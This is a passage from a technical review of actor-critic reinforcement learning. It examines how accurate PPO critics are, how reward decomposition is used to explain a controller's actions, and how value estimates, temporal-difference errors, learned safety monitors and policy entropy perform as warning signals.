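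Both results can hold because of how the training target is calculated. With the study's settings of γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the target depends mainly on recorded rewards for about 17 steps and on the critic's earlier estimates after that, whereas the return counts rewards over roughly 100 steps. On new states, the target therefore contains the critic's own errors. The error against returns was also small on the training data, so the critic's weakness was in generalising to new states, even ones that the same policy visits. If each return came from a single run, part of the 50 per cent would be random variation rather than critic error.

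Yet agents trained without a critic earned just over a tenth as much reward. During training, the algorithm subtracts the critic's estimates from the returns as a baseline to make its updates less noisy, and even a rough baseline helps. Suppose half the states in a batch are worth 100 and half are worth 300, and returns vary around each value with a standard deviation of 10. Without a critic, subtracting the batch average of 200 leaves deviations with a mean square of 100² + 10² = 10,100. If the algorithm first subtracts the estimates of a critic that returns half of each true value, and then subtracts the average of what remains, the mean square falls to 50² + 10² = 2,600. A perfect critic reduces it to 100.

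Ilyas and colleagues found the same order. Repeated estimates of the policy gradient agreed with each other best when the baseline was a value function fitted to five million state-action pairs. They agreed much less when the baseline was the ordinary critic, and slightly less still with no baseline. Successful training is therefore weak evidence that the critic's value estimates are accurate.

In a later paper, *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, Marchesini and Amato (2023) also report that critics struggle to fit the actual returns, though they do not repeat the 50 per cent measurement. They searched among randomly altered copies of the critic for a better fit, and the resulting policies earned higher returns on common continuous-control benchmarks.

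### A trading game with a known solution

*When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (Wong and Campajola, 2026) tests PPO in a game whose best strategy mathematicians had already worked out. PPO plays a broker who receives orders from an informed trader, who responds to a signal that predicts the price, and from uninformed clients, who trade at random. These orders change the broker's inventory, and the broker can offset the changes by trading on the open market. Fast trading is expensive, but any inventory left at the end incurs a penalty equal to its square.

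At each of the game's 5,000 steps, the actor receives seven numbers, including both inventories, the signal and the time remaining, and outputs a trading rate between −100 and 100. The actor and critic each have two hidden layers of 64 units. With seven inputs and one output, such a network has 4,737 weights and biases, about the same as the lander's policy. The best trading rate is a weighted sum of five state variables, with weights that change over time, so Wong and Campajola could calculate it in every state that PPO reached.

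Five networks with different seeds were trained for four million steps each, and the checkpoint with the highest payoff on 50 validation runs was tested on 250 new ones. PPO came fairly close to the right action when there were no uninformed clients, but did badly when there were, with an average payoff of −7.06 compared with 0.13 for the reference strategy.

Wong and Campajola ran a supervised control to test whether the network was too small. They trained a network of the same shape to copy the correct actions, then let it play, and it stayed close to the reference. Two layers of 64 units can therefore represent the right action in the game without uninformed clients, the only version in which they ran the control. The paper's abstract extends this conclusion to the harder version with uninformed clients, which is plausible because the best action there is still a weighted sum, but the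 control doesn't demonstrate it.

| Measurement | Uninformed orders | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Action error of the supervised network in play | None | 2.06 |
| Action error of PPO | None | 5.49 |
| Action error of PPO | Random | 20.4 |
| Explained variance of the critic | Random | 0.93 ± 0.07 |
| Correct rankings of two actions | Random | 51.7 per cent |

The action errors are root-mean-square differences from the right trading rate. The explained variance comes from a group of tests on the reward, in which the unmodified setup averaged −5.75 rather than −7.06. Wong and Campajola don't say which of these networks they used for the ranking test.

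The critic had a high explained variance of 0.93. Wong and Campajola also compared its estimates with simulated returns at 24 states per seed and found that they distinguished generally better states from generally worse ones. They then tested whether its estimates could rank two actions in the same state. At each of 120 states, they tried the policy's trading rate and rates 10 units above and below it. They ranked these actions by the immediate reward plus the critic's estimate for the next state, and compared that ranking with one from 32 complete simulated runs per action, in which the policy chose all later actions.

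Both actions faced the same random market movements in each pair of runs, which greatly reduces the number of runs needed. If two independent returns each have a standard deviation of 10, measuring their difference to within 1 takes 769 runs per action. If shared randomness gives the returns a correlation of 0.9, 77 pairs are enough.

The critic ranked 62 of the 120 pairs of actions correctly, or 51.7 per cent, which is within the 41 to 59 per cent that guessing would usually give. Noisy simulations don't explain this result, because the critic was right only 49.3 per cent of the time on the 71 pairs that the simulations could clearly separate. The Pearson correlation between the critic's differences and the simulated ones was 0.216, but the Spearman correlation, which uses only their ranks, was 0.053. This suggests that a few large differences account for much of the Pearson correlation.

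An engineer could use this critic to explain an action by pointing to the higher value estimate for the state it leads to. At these 120 states, that explanation would have been no better than chance, even though the critic's explained variance was 0.93.

The result comes from one game and from policies that played it badly. Wong and Campajola did not report the ranking test for the version without uninformed clients, where PPO did better. The test would also be less informative for an excellent policy. The payoff in this game falls with the square of the distance from the best action, so if the policy's action is nearly right, moving it 10 units up or down lowers the payoff by nearly the same amount. A test of a good policy would need to compare its action with a worse one, instead of comparing two actions on either side of it.

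### Why a critic can rank states but not actions

In the trading game, two rates that differ by 20 units lead to broker inventories that differ by only 20 × 0.0002 = 0.004 after one step. The critic therefore has to rank two almost identical states. Its overall accuracy depends on the height of its value curve, but this ranking depends on the curve's slope.

A critic can have high explained variance and still rank nearby states poorly. Suppose the cart's critic returns the exact value plus an error of 0.7 sin(20x), for positions spread evenly between −2 and 2. Its explained variance is 0.93, but it ranks two positions a millimetre apart incorrectly about 42 per cent of the time, because the error curve is often steeper than the true value curve. The broker's critic may err in a different pattern.

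Shorter time steps make the problem worse. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) proves, under smoothness conditions, that the advantage divided by the length of the time step approaches a limit as the steps get shorter. So the advantage shrinks in proportion to the step, but nothing makes the critic's error shrink with it. In the trading game, trading at a rate of 20 instead of 0 for one step adds 0.0012 × 20² × 0.0002 ≈ 0.0001 in execution costs, which is tiny compared with the average payoff of −7.

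A critic's estimates can also vary too little between states. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that write solutions to mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the state was the text so far. Simulated continuations showed that the chance of success often changed sharply from one part of a solution to the next, while the critic's estimate barely changed. During training, the critic became better at separating correct solutions from incorrect ones, but its estimates varied less within each solution.

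Part of their explanation is algebraic. With no discounting, λ = 1 and a reward R only at the end, all T states in a run have the same training target. The squared error then splits into two parts:

(1/T) Σ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)²,

where vₜ is the critic's estimate at step t and v̄ is the average over the run. The second part penalises any variation within the run. The true value still minimises the expected error, so a flexible critic with unlimited data would not be flat. The penalty matters when data or training time is limited. Li and colleagues also found that neighbouring states produce nearly the same update, which further pulls their estimates together. Training the critic on only a few well-separated states per solution reduced its error by 11 to 36 per cent, depending on the position in the solution.

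These are large networks with long texts as input, but Li and colleagues also ran a small control experiment in FrozenLake, a grid on which an agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes. The critic's map of values became smoother and less accurate as they enlarged the grid and kept the training settings fixed. This is a reason to run extra checks on a small control policy when its state space is large.

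*VinePPO* (2024), a study of language models, estimated the true value of each state from 256 simulated continuations and counted the critic's estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of that value. By this measure, the critic's accuracy rose to 65 per cent during training. But its accuracy at picking the best of five possible next steps stayed near chance for most of training.

*Relative Value Learning* (2026) trained PPO's critic on differences in value between states instead of absolute values. This version beat standard PPO on 30 of 49 Atari games. The evidence is modest because 49 coin tosses would give at least 30 heads about 8 per cent of the time, and because the networks worked from images.

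A poor one-step ranking doesn't prove that the critic caused PPO's failure, though Wong and Campajola call it a plausible source. With their setting of λ = 0.99, PPO's advantage estimates draw on recorded rewards from about 100 steps as well as on the next state.

They tried to improve the learning signal with reward shaping, using the exact value function as the potential. This is close to ideal because the expected shaped reward at each step is zero for the best action and falls with the square of the distance from it, so the reward immediately reflects an action's later consequences. Five networks trained with this reward earned 1.57 more on average than five matched networks trained without it, but the 95 per cent interval ran from −5.00 to 8.14. The network with shaping did better in three of the five pairs. The interval includes both a serious loss and a gain large enough to remove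 the entire shortfall, so the test neither confirms nor rules out a substantial benefit.

In another experiment, Wong and Campajola halved the cost of trading and had PPO learn adjustments to the old exact strategy, which they kept fixed. All five networks improved the payoff, but by an average of only 0.005, or 2.2 per cent of the gap to the new best strategy. Starting near a good policy therefore didn't make the remaining improvement easy to learn.

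With the informed trader's inventory and signal hidden, a controller that estimated both from past trades earned 0.1297, almost the full reference payoff. Past trades therefore contained enough information for good control, but PPO with the feedforward network earned −21.7.

### Values as alarms

A fall in the critic's value estimate can give false alarms if an engineer uses it as a warning during operation, because the value also falls when things go well. For example, a lander about to touch down safely has a value of about 100 from the expected landing bonus, and the value drops to 0 after landing because there is no more reward to earn. The temporal-difference error δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), which PPO uses in its advantage estimate, avoids this false alarm because it includes the reward just received.

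With a perfect critic, δ averages zero in normal operation, and a fault can push it far from zero. At x = 2, the cart's random moves give δ a standard deviation of about 0.1. If the motor jams there, the cart stays at x = 2 when the controller commands a move of −1, but the reward still includes the penalty for that move. Then δ = −5 + 0.9 × (−6.70) + 6.70 = −4.33, whose magnitude would exceed any reasonable threshold.

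A temporal-difference alarm may miss a sensor fault entirely. Suppose the position sensor always reads one metre too high. The cart settles around a reading of zero, which is a metre from the mark. If the reward is calculated from the same sensor, then the reward, the value and δ all look normal. The alarm can detect only faults that disturb the relationship between readings, rewards and estimates, and only after the disturbance has occurred. These calculations also assume a perfect critic. None of the experiments with trained critics described above measured the detection rate or false alarms of a temporal-difference alarm.

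*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor that learns warning patterns from past failures. The agents were deep Q-networks, which estimate an action value for every command and choose the highest, so the results don't apply directly to PPO. The monitor divides action values into intervals and groups states whose values all fall into the same intervals. As an episode unfolds, it records which groups the agent has visited, and a random forest, a collection of decision trees, uses this record to estimate the probability of a safety violation. The monitor raises an alarm when the upper end of a 95 per cent interval around this estimate reaches 50 per cent.

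Zolfagharian and colleagues tested it on 1,000 episodes of each task. A violation meant leaving the track in Cart-Pole (where the agent balances a pole on a cart), crossing the left border in Mountain-Car, and colliding with another vehicle in Highway Driving. The table also gives results for a stricter rule, under which the lower end of the interval must reach 50 per cent.

| Task | Violations detected, upper end | False alarms, upper end | Average steps left, upper end | False alarms, lower end | Average steps left, lower end |
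|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104.5 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Mountain-Car | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74.2 | 1 | 50.8 |
| Highway Driving | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3.1 | 38 | 3.0 |

In Cart-Pole and Mountain-Car, the monitor detected every violation with plenty of time to react. In Highway Driving, it missed about a third of the collisions, and 46 of its 86 alarms were false. The false-alarm rate was only 4.8 per cent because most episodes were safe. The stricter rule removed all the false alarms in Cart-Pole but shortened the warning by about 21 steps. It made little difference in Highway Driving.

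The monitor learns which groups of states preceded failures, rather than treating a low value as danger. Training it required 215 to 279 unsafe episodes per task, all from the agent it would later monitor. A real machine can't supply hundreds of crashes, so the failures would have to come from a simulator. The test episodes came from the same kind of random runs as the training episodes, so the monitor's response to new faults is unknown.

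Zolfagharian and colleagues prefer action values to the raw state partly because action values are more compact. That is a good reason when the input is an image, but in Mountain-Car the state has two numbers and there are three action values, so a monitor for a small controller could use the state itself. PPO's critic would provide less information than a deep Q-network because it returns only one number per state.

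### States outside training

A critic returns a number for every input, including states for which it had no training data. Suppose a critic for the cart is exact between −2 and 2 and continues in a straight line beyond that range, as networks with ReLU units eventually do. At x = 10 it returns −58, while the true value is −162. A network with tanh units levels off instead, because each unit's output is bounded. Its estimate could stay close to −6.70, its value at the edge of the training range, so an alarm set at −10 would not go off.

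Experiments on large networks suggest that accuracy declines even before the states become this unusual. In *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Moon, Lee and Song (2022) studied agents that play video games from images and measured whether a training update that reduced the critic's error in one state also reduced it in another. The updates became less compatible as the number of training levels rose towards 200, which Moon and colleagues interpret as a sign that the critic memorises individual states. A small network with eight inputs may memorise less, but Ilyas and colleagues found the 50 per cent error in networks with layers of only 64 units.

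*Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho, 2023) describes a monitor for problems with a finite number of states and actions. The monitor calculates the bias and variance of a value estimate from the recorded transitions. It reports the quality of learning as "unverified" until the agent has tried every action in every state at least once.

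The police patrol example has 18 states and three actions, or 54 combinations. Dividing each of the lander's six continuous readings into ten intervals gives 16 million combinations, counting the two leg contacts and four commands, so the method can't cover the lander at any useful resolution. SMARLA can detect a group of states that was missing from its training data. Zolfagharian and colleagues considered stopping the agent then, but chose to ignore the new group and continue with the others, so an unfamiliar state doesn't trigger an alarm by itself.

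The Monte Carlo test can be used even in states that were rare or absent in the training data, such as an extreme tilt or an unusually high speed, if the simulator is realistic in those states. An engineer can start the simulator in one of them and compare the returns with the critic's estimate. The errors in such states need a separate score, because a few bad estimates can have little effect on an average over thousands of familiar states.

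## Experiments with rewards split into components

A critic that accurately predicts the total reward may not show whether a low value comes from fuel use or from the risk of a crash. Engineers can find out by logging each reward component while the controller runs, training a critic that estimates a separate value for each component, or training a model to predict each component's return under a finished policy.

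Logging the reward components is the simplest experiment, because the reward code already computes them. When the lander fires its main engine, the log might show −0.3 for fuel and +1.2 for shaping at that step. If the burn makes a safe landing possible, the landing bonus appears only at the end of the episode. Adding up each component's discounted rewards from the burn onwards gives one sample of that component's return, which is partly due to chance in that run. The log also can't show what would have happened with the engine off.

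A learned value for a reward component averages over many runs. If the network predicting it takes the action as an input, it can also estimate the result of an alternative action. Training a critic alongside the policy means its target changes as the policy changes, whereas fitting a predictor afterwards keeps the target fixed but requires extra simulation to collect data.

### Reasons for choosing one action over another

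*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) defined the reward difference explanation, which subtracts the component action values of one action from those of another. The earlier comparison between moving the cart and letting it stand still was one such explanation. Because the list of differences gets long when there are many components, the paper also defined a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation.

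Suppose a lander's controller fires the main engine instead of doing nothing, and the component action values differ as follows.

| Component | Main engine minus doing nothing |
|---|---|
| Velocity | +14 |
| Landing | +9 |
| Angle | +3 |
| Main-engine fuel | −8 |
| Position | −7 |
| Side-engine fuel | −1 |
| Total | +10 |

The disadvantages add up to 16. Velocity alone contributes 14, but velocity and landing together contribute 23. These two components therefore form the positive part of the explanation, which is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages.

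The negative part shows why both benefits are necessary. Without landing, the smaller benefit, only 14 would remain. The smallest set of disadvantages that exceeds 14 is main-engine fuel and position, which add up to 15. The explanation is therefore that the benefits for velocity and landing outweigh the disadvantages in main-engine fuel and position. It omits angle and side-engine fuel. If an action is better on every component, both the positive and negative parts are empty.

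The result depends on how the designer split the reward. If velocity had separate horizontal and vertical components worth 7 each, landing plus one velocity component would only equal the disadvantages of 16, so the positive part would need all three components.

These explanations also require accurate component values. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested three learning algorithms in Cliffworld, a grid small enough to solve exactly, with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure. Their own algorithm updates every component using the next action with the highest total value. Another, based on SARSA, uses the action that the exploring agent takes next. These two algorithms learned the best policy, and their component values almost matched the exact ones.

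The third was the hybrid reward architecture, which calculates each component's value as if the agent's next action will be the best one for that component alone. In the cell below the treasure, its agent walked into a wall until the episode ended, collecting neither the treasure nor the gold. Its value for gold included a later trip to collect the gold, but taking the treasure would have ended the episode before the agent could make that trip.

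The close match in Cliffworld is weak evidence about neural-network critics, because the networks there were linear and had one input per grid cell, much like a lookup table. In Lunar Lander, where the networks had one hidden layer of 64 units, the first two algorithms learned to land consistently, but the hybrid architecture's policy kept getting worse.

### A PPO critic with several outputs

The engineer can learn component values in PPO by giving the critic one output per component and training each output on that component's reward. The lander's critic has 4,801 parameters, and each extra output adds 64 weights and a bias. A version with nine outputs has 5,321 parameters, whereas nine separate critics would have 43,209.

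The algorithm then computes a temporal-difference error for each component c,

δ_c = r_c + γV_c(s′) − V_c(s).

Adding these up gives r + γV(s′) − V(s), the ordinary error, where V is the sum of the outputs. Generalised advantage estimation adds up the errors at successive steps with fixed weights, so the component advantages also add up to the total:

A = Σ_k (γλ)^k Σ_c δ_{c,k} = Σ_c A_c.

The engine burn used earlier to illustrate PPO, with an error of 5.75, could split like this:

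| | Landing or crash | Shaping | Main-engine fuel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value before | 80 | 50 | −10 | 120 |
| Reward | 0 | 2.3 | −0.3 | 2 |
| Value after | 84 | 50 | −9 | 125 |
| Error δ | 3.16 | 1.80 | 0.79 | 5.75 |

The policy update uses only the total advantage. The component advantages add up to this total only if every component uses the same γ and λ. Many PPO implementations also standardise the advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The engineer then has to divide every component by the standard deviation of the total, because standardising each one separately would give a trivial fuel penalty the same weight as a crash.

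The component values can be wrong and still add up to the right total, for example if the landing value is 20 too high and the shaping value is 20 too low. Each output therefore needs its own check against simulated returns. The advantage of a single recorded action also includes luck from the steps that followed.

### Component values in soft actor-critic

MacGlashan and colleagues trained component values with soft actor-critic (SAC) instead of PPO. SAC is off-policy, meaning it trains on stored data from earlier versions of the policy, and its critic estimates action values. Their variant, SAC-D, gives the critic one output per reward component and adds up the outputs before improving the actor. SAC also rewards the policy for randomness, and SAC-D treats this entropy bonus as an extra component.

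The first version of SAC-D did significantly worse than ordinary SAC, partly because of how it combined two critics. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because an actor that maximises a single critic's output tends to find actions whose value the critic overestimates. The first version of SAC-D took the lower estimate for each component separately. Suppose one critic returns 10 and −4, for a total of 6, and the other returns 7 and −2, for a total of 5. The lower estimates are then 7 and −4, for a total of 3, which is below both critics' totals. The fix is to take all the components from the critic with the lower total, here 7 and −2.

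The other problem was that the components share layers, so their updates can conflict and a component with very large errors can dominate training. MacGlashan and colleagues added conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), an existing method that reweights the updates at every step to help the component that would otherwise improve least.

The comparison covered eight tasks: Lunar Lander, two versions of Bipedal Walker, and five tasks with other simulated robots. Each algorithm was trained ten times per task, using settings previously published for SAC. With both repairs, SAC-D scored slightly higher than SAC overall, though its results varied more. It did significantly better on the harder Bipedal Walker, which adds obstacles. Another comparison with a fixed ratio of training steps to simulation steps gave the same result, so differences in computing speed don't explain the result.

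With only the first repair, SAC-D performed close to SAC on most tasks but much worse on Ant, a four-legged robot. Even an untrained policy seldom makes Ant's episodes end early, so the stored data contained few early endings. When an episode does end early, future progress rewards and control costs both disappear. These changes partly cancel in the total, but a component critic has to learn each in full, and its errors became very large. When MacGlashan and colleagues removed early endings from the task, SAC-D's performance came much closer to SAC's.

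CAGrad makes training much slower. On the harder Bipedal Walker, SAC ran 174 training steps per second, SAC-D ran 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad ran only 26. Standard PPO has a single critic, so it doesn't have the problem with paired estimates, but outputs that share layers could still conflict.

### The influence metric

A component's influence would ideally be the distance that the best action moves when the designer removes the component and trains again. Since retraining for every component is expensive, MacGlashan and colleagues use an approximation. They remove component i from the total action value and measure how much the slope changes at the policy's action:

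I_i = λ‖∇_a Q(s, a) − ∇_a Q_¬i(s, a)‖.

Here Q_¬i is the action value without component i, and λ is a step size. The two action values differ only by the weighted component w_iQ_i, so the formula reduces to λ‖∇_a w_iQ_i(s, a)‖. It measures how steeply the component's value changes with the action, so adding 1,000 points to that value for every action would leave the component's influence unchanged.

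For the cart at x = 2 and action −1, the position component has a slope of −2.32 and the control component a slope of +1.42. A larger move towards the mark would therefore raise the position component and lower the control component. Each component's fractional influence is the size of its slope divided by the sum of both sizes, which gives 62 per cent for position and 38 per cent for control.

None of these percentages can exceed 50 at the action with the highest total value, because the slopes there must cancel. For the cart this action is −1.18, where the slopes are −1.89 and +1.89, so each component has exactly 50 per cent. With more components the limit is the same, because each slope has to balance the sum of the others. If the list of components is complete, a larger share means that the action isn't at a peak of the estimated value. The actor may still be learning, or the action may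 be at the edge of its permitted range.

On one run of the harder Bipedal Walker, the reward for moving forward generally had more influence than the penalty for falling. The penalty had more influence only when the robot was close to falling into a pit and when it got stuck and stood still.

In Lunar Lander, the crash penalty's influence was high early in training, then declined, while the shaping terms for position, angle and velocity stayed influential. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that the agent may rely too much on shaping. Exact potential-based shaping would have no influence, but the lander's shaping reward omits the discount factor, so it can favour some actions over others.

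PPO's critic can't provide this metric because it doesn't take the action as an input.

### Three problems found with component values

In Lunar Lander, the component predictions generally matched the returns, but the landing prediction went flat after touchdown while the actual discounted return kept rising. The simulator gives the landing bonus many steps after touchdown, and the agent's inputs stay constant during the wait, so no critic could estimate from them how much time was left. MacGlashan and colleagues added an input that counts the steps since the lander stopped moving, then trained new predictors with and without it and tested both on 200 successful landings. Over the last 25 steps, the added input reduced the typical error from 5.61 to 1.05 and raised the correlation with the returns from 0.52 to nearly 1. An engineer could make the same diagnosis with a multi-output PPO critic,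 since the diagnosis requires only state values.

The second problem was that the predicted crash value sometimes rose above zero after the agent had learned to land, even though a crash can only reduce the agent's score. Capping the training target at zero and penalising positive predictions fixed this. The changes made the predictions easier to interpret but did not improve the policy's performance. The problem was most pronounced when MacGlashan and colleagues cut the stored data to 20,000 steps, and they used that setting for the demonstration.

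In the harder Bipedal Walker, the problem was the reward itself. An untrained robot falls far more often than it walks, so it can learn to stand still. Early in training, the falling penalty had much more influence than the forward reward, and the predicted forward reward was close to zero. MacGlashan and colleagues lowered the penalty's weight to 0.01 and gradually raised it to nearly 1 over a million training steps. Across ten runs, the robots made significantly more progress in the first 200,000 steps. SAC-D eventually learned good policies on both tasks without these changes, so the benefit was faster diagnosis and faster early learning.

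### Predicting component returns for a finished policy

An engineer can fit a component predictor with only the finished controller. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) does this for two network controllers. One chooses the quality of each piece of a video stream, and its reward combines quality, quality changes and stalling. The other sets the sending rate of an internet connection, and its reward combines throughput, delay and loss.

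The method runs the fixed controller on recorded network conditions and adds up the discounted rewards for each component. Some runs follow the controller throughout. Others start with an exploratory action and then follow the controller, so the data also cover actions the controller wouldn't normally choose. A neural network learns to predict the component returns from the state and the action.

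The predictor receives the controller's internal features instead of the raw state. This reduced the variance early in training, but the features may leave out information that affects a reward component without affecting the controller's action. The lander has only eight inputs, so an engineer could easily supply the raw state as well.

Patel and colleagues compared the predictions with returns on network recordings held out of training. As baselines, they estimated each return by simulating the controller on recordings drawn at random from the training set, or from a group of recordings with similar conditions. CrystalBox had the lowest error for all three components of both controllers, both for the actions the controllers took and for alternative actions. It produced each prediction in under 10 milliseconds, compared with 50 to 250 for the baselines.

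CrystalBox predicts better than two ways of guessing future network conditions, but this comparison doesn't show how it performs against a component critic trained alongside the policy.

The CrystalBox paper also used the predictions to detect large drops in performance. For video, CrystalBox detected most long stalls and quality drops with few false alarms. The baselines missed every long stall. They detected more of the quality drops than CrystalBox did, but with more false alarms.

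In another test, Patel and colleagues looked at states where the video controller lowered the quality although conditions seemed good. With a weight of 100 on stalling, the stalling component usually differed the most between lowering the quality and keeping it steady. With weights of 25 and 10, the controller made fewer such drops, and stalling was less often the main reason.

Patel and colleagues tried training the controller and predictor together for the internet connection, but it didn't help. Giving more weight to the controller's training made the predictions worse, while giving more weight to the predictor's training made the controller worse without improving the predictions. They suggest that the returns are already noisy and that a changing policy makes them harder to learn.

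### Explanations for controllers trained against disturbances

A controller trained to withstand disturbances may choose an action that looks wasteful in calm conditions. *RAISE* (2026) presents a method for explaining such choices. The controller is trained against an adversary, a second network that learns to reduce the reward. During training, the executed action is 90 per cent the controller's and 10 per cent the adversary's. The training algorithm is based on deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which is off-policy like SAC and uses an action-value critic. *RAISE* uses a separate critic for each reward component.

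The method explains a choice by comparing the component values of two actions under the same adversarial disturbance. In a continuous version of Cliffworld, the researchers compared the robust controller's action with that of an ordinary DDPG controller. At the start, avoiding the cliff accounted for 92 per cent of the differences in value between the two actions and favoured the robust controller's action. Consistent with this, the robust controller took a wider path around the cliff.

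Leaving out the disturbance changed the explanation at three of the five states examined. At two of these, every component then favoured the ordinary controller's action, so no component supported the robust controller's action. However, the adversary's action depends only on the state, so the disturbance used in the comparison may not be the worst one for both actions.

The researchers also doubled the mass of a simulated hopping robot. Just before the ordinary controller fell, the difference in the component for staying upright was 0.78 ± 0.14 in favour of the robust action, on a scale where the sizes of all the differences add up to 1. The control-cost difference was −0.04 ± 0.25. The researchers interpret this as using more energy to survive, but they tested only five starting states and the control-cost difference varied widely, so the data support the survival benefit much better than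 the extra energy use.

The critics gave the ordinary action a higher total value than the robust controller's action in 35 to 45 per cent of the Cliffworld states the controller visited, with various amounts of added noise. In these cases the method returns "none" instead of an explanation. Between 70 and 85 per cent of them were near-ties. In the rest, roughly 5 to 14 per cent of all states, the critics gave another action a clearly higher value than the controller's choice, so their component values couldn't explain that choice.

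*RAISE* uses separate critics because shared layers might mix the components' explanations, but it doesn't test whether they do. Going from one component to three increased the time for 10,000 updates on the hopping robot from 38 to 58 seconds. For networks as small as the lander's, the extra training time for separate critics is likely to be acceptable.

### Using the explained predictions to choose the action

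In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) designed a network that must use its predictions to choose an action. For each action, one part of the network predicts the future totals of features a person has chosen, such as changes in speed, engine use and whether the lander lands safely. A second part turns these predictions into a single action value, and the agent takes the action with the highest value.

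Lin and colleagues call an explanation sound if its contributions add up exactly to the difference between the two action values. When the second part of the network is nonlinear, they calculate the contributions with integrated gradients, which averages the action value's slope with respect to each prediction along a straight line from one action's predictions to the other's.

Suppose the action value is the product of two predictions, which are 1 and 1 for one action and 3 and 2 for another. The action values are then 1 and 6, a difference of 5. Along the line between the two pairs of predictions, the action value has an average slope of 1.5 with respect to the first prediction, which changes by 2 and so contributes 3. The average slope with respect to the second is 2, and it changes by 1, so it contributes the other 2. Crediting all 5 points to the first prediction would also be sound,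 so soundness alone doesn't determine the split.

The deep Q-network agents performed as well as standard deep Q-networks in Lunar Lander and Cart-Pole, over ten runs each. By the end of training, their predictions were close to simulated outcomes. In one Lunar Lander state, the agent fired the main engine instead of the left engine, mainly because of its predictions for velocity and safe landing. Firing the left engine would have sped up an already dangerous rotation.

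In a Cart-Pole example, the agent correctly pushed the cart left when it was near the right end of the track, and the explanation pointed to the cart's position. In the mirror-image state near the left end, the agent mistakenly pushed left again, towards the edge, and the explanation pointed to the pole's angle. Lin and colleagues concluded that the agent hadn't learned the importance of the left boundary, probably because it had rarely been near it in training.

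This design has to be part of the network from the start, and it relies on comparing the values of a limited set of actions, so it can't be used to explain an existing PPO controller.

### The reward and the network's computation

As the cart example showed, component values describe what follows from an action, not how the network selected it. How serious this objection is depends on the role the components play in choosing the action or training the network.

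| Method | How the components relate to the action |
|---|---|
| Juozapaitis and colleagues | The agent takes the action with the highest sum of component values. |
| Lin and colleagues | The agent takes the action whose predictions produce the highest action value. |
| MacGlashan and colleagues | The actor's training follows the slope of the summed component values. |
| *RAISE* | The actor's training follows the same kind of slope, with a disturbance added. |
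| PPO critic with several outputs | The sum of the component advantages determines each policy update. |
| Patel and colleagues | The components play no part, because the predictor learns from a finished policy. |

The first two methods build the explanation from numbers that the agent compares when it acts, so the explanation can be faithful even if the predictions are wrong, as in the mirrored Cart-Pole state. CrystalBox, by contrast, can accurately predict the consequences of an action even though the controller never used those predictions.

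Influence tests part of the link between the components and the policy. In Bipedal Walker, it identified the falling penalty as the obstacle to walking, and lowering that penalty's weight changed what the robots learned. This is stronger evidence than a plausible chart, but it concerns learning, not the computation inside a trained actor. Predicting returns on new data tests whether the stated consequences are accurate. Neither test shows which inputs the actor used. To find that out, an engineer has to change the inputs and observe how the actor responds.

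### Rewards without a natural split

In standard Cart-Pole, the reward is 1 for every step until the episode ends, so dividing it into parts would explain nothing. Lin and colleagues predict other quantities, such as whether the cart will leave the track to the left or the right, or whether the pole will fall. An engineer could fit similar predictors to a trained PPO policy by using CrystalBox's procedure with these events in place of reward components. Without discounting, each prediction would be the probability of a particular ending. The predictions wouldn't add up to the state value.

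*RAISE* proposes a similar approach for rewards that the designer can't inspect, using separate critics for measurable signals such as collisions or energy use. It warns that these explanations may not fully match the objective the policy was trained on.

A reward can also combine meaningful factors without adding them, for example by multiplying speed by a score for staying upright. If speed rises from 2 to 3 and the score from 0.5 to 0.9, the reward rises by 1.7, from 1 to 2.7. Speed accounts for 0.5 of that increase if it is changed first, but 0.9 if it is changed second. The engineer can avoid choosing an arbitrary order by predicting speed and uprightness separately, each in its own unit.

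## Tests of policy entropy as a warning signal

Policy entropy is easy to monitor, and researchers have proposed it as a warning signal in three conflicting ways. High entropy is supposed to mark an unfamiliar state, low entropy is supposed to mark a state where a mistake would have serious consequences, and a sudden fall in entropy is supposed to reveal a failing training run. If the lander's policy becomes nearly certain just above the ground, an engineer could therefore find the same reading reassuring or alarming.

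### Unfamiliar levels in a video game

Sedlmeier and colleagues tested their entropy detector on software-generated levels of CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent's input is a 64-by-64-pixel colour image, or 12,288 numbers, and its network has convolutional layers, so its policy is very different from the lander's. The agent's actions are discrete.

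The researchers used PPO to train an agent 40 times, each time on four levels for 2.5 million steps. They kept the eight policies that reached the maximum return. They then ran each policy on its four training levels and a series of new ones, and compared its entropy in about 10,000 states from each set of levels.

They scored the detector by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar state gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The table includes three detectors that learn from recorded images and ignore the policy: an autoencoder, which flags images it reconstructs badly, and two methods that train a classifier on artificial outliers.

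| Detector | Median AUC over eight policies |
|---|---|
| Entropy after the first training update | 0.74 |
| Artificial outliers, one generator | 0.69 |
| Artificial outliers, several generators | 0.65 |
| Autoencoder | 0.65 |
| Entropy after the last training update | 0.63 |

The AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.78 after the first update and from 0.52 to 0.76 after the last.

This order weakens the hypothesis behind the detector. If training lowers entropy in familiar states and leaves it higher elsewhere, the two groups should move further apart as training continues. Sedlmeier and colleagues took the fall in entropy during training as confirmation, but the groups became harder to separate, evidently because training had also lowered entropy on new levels.

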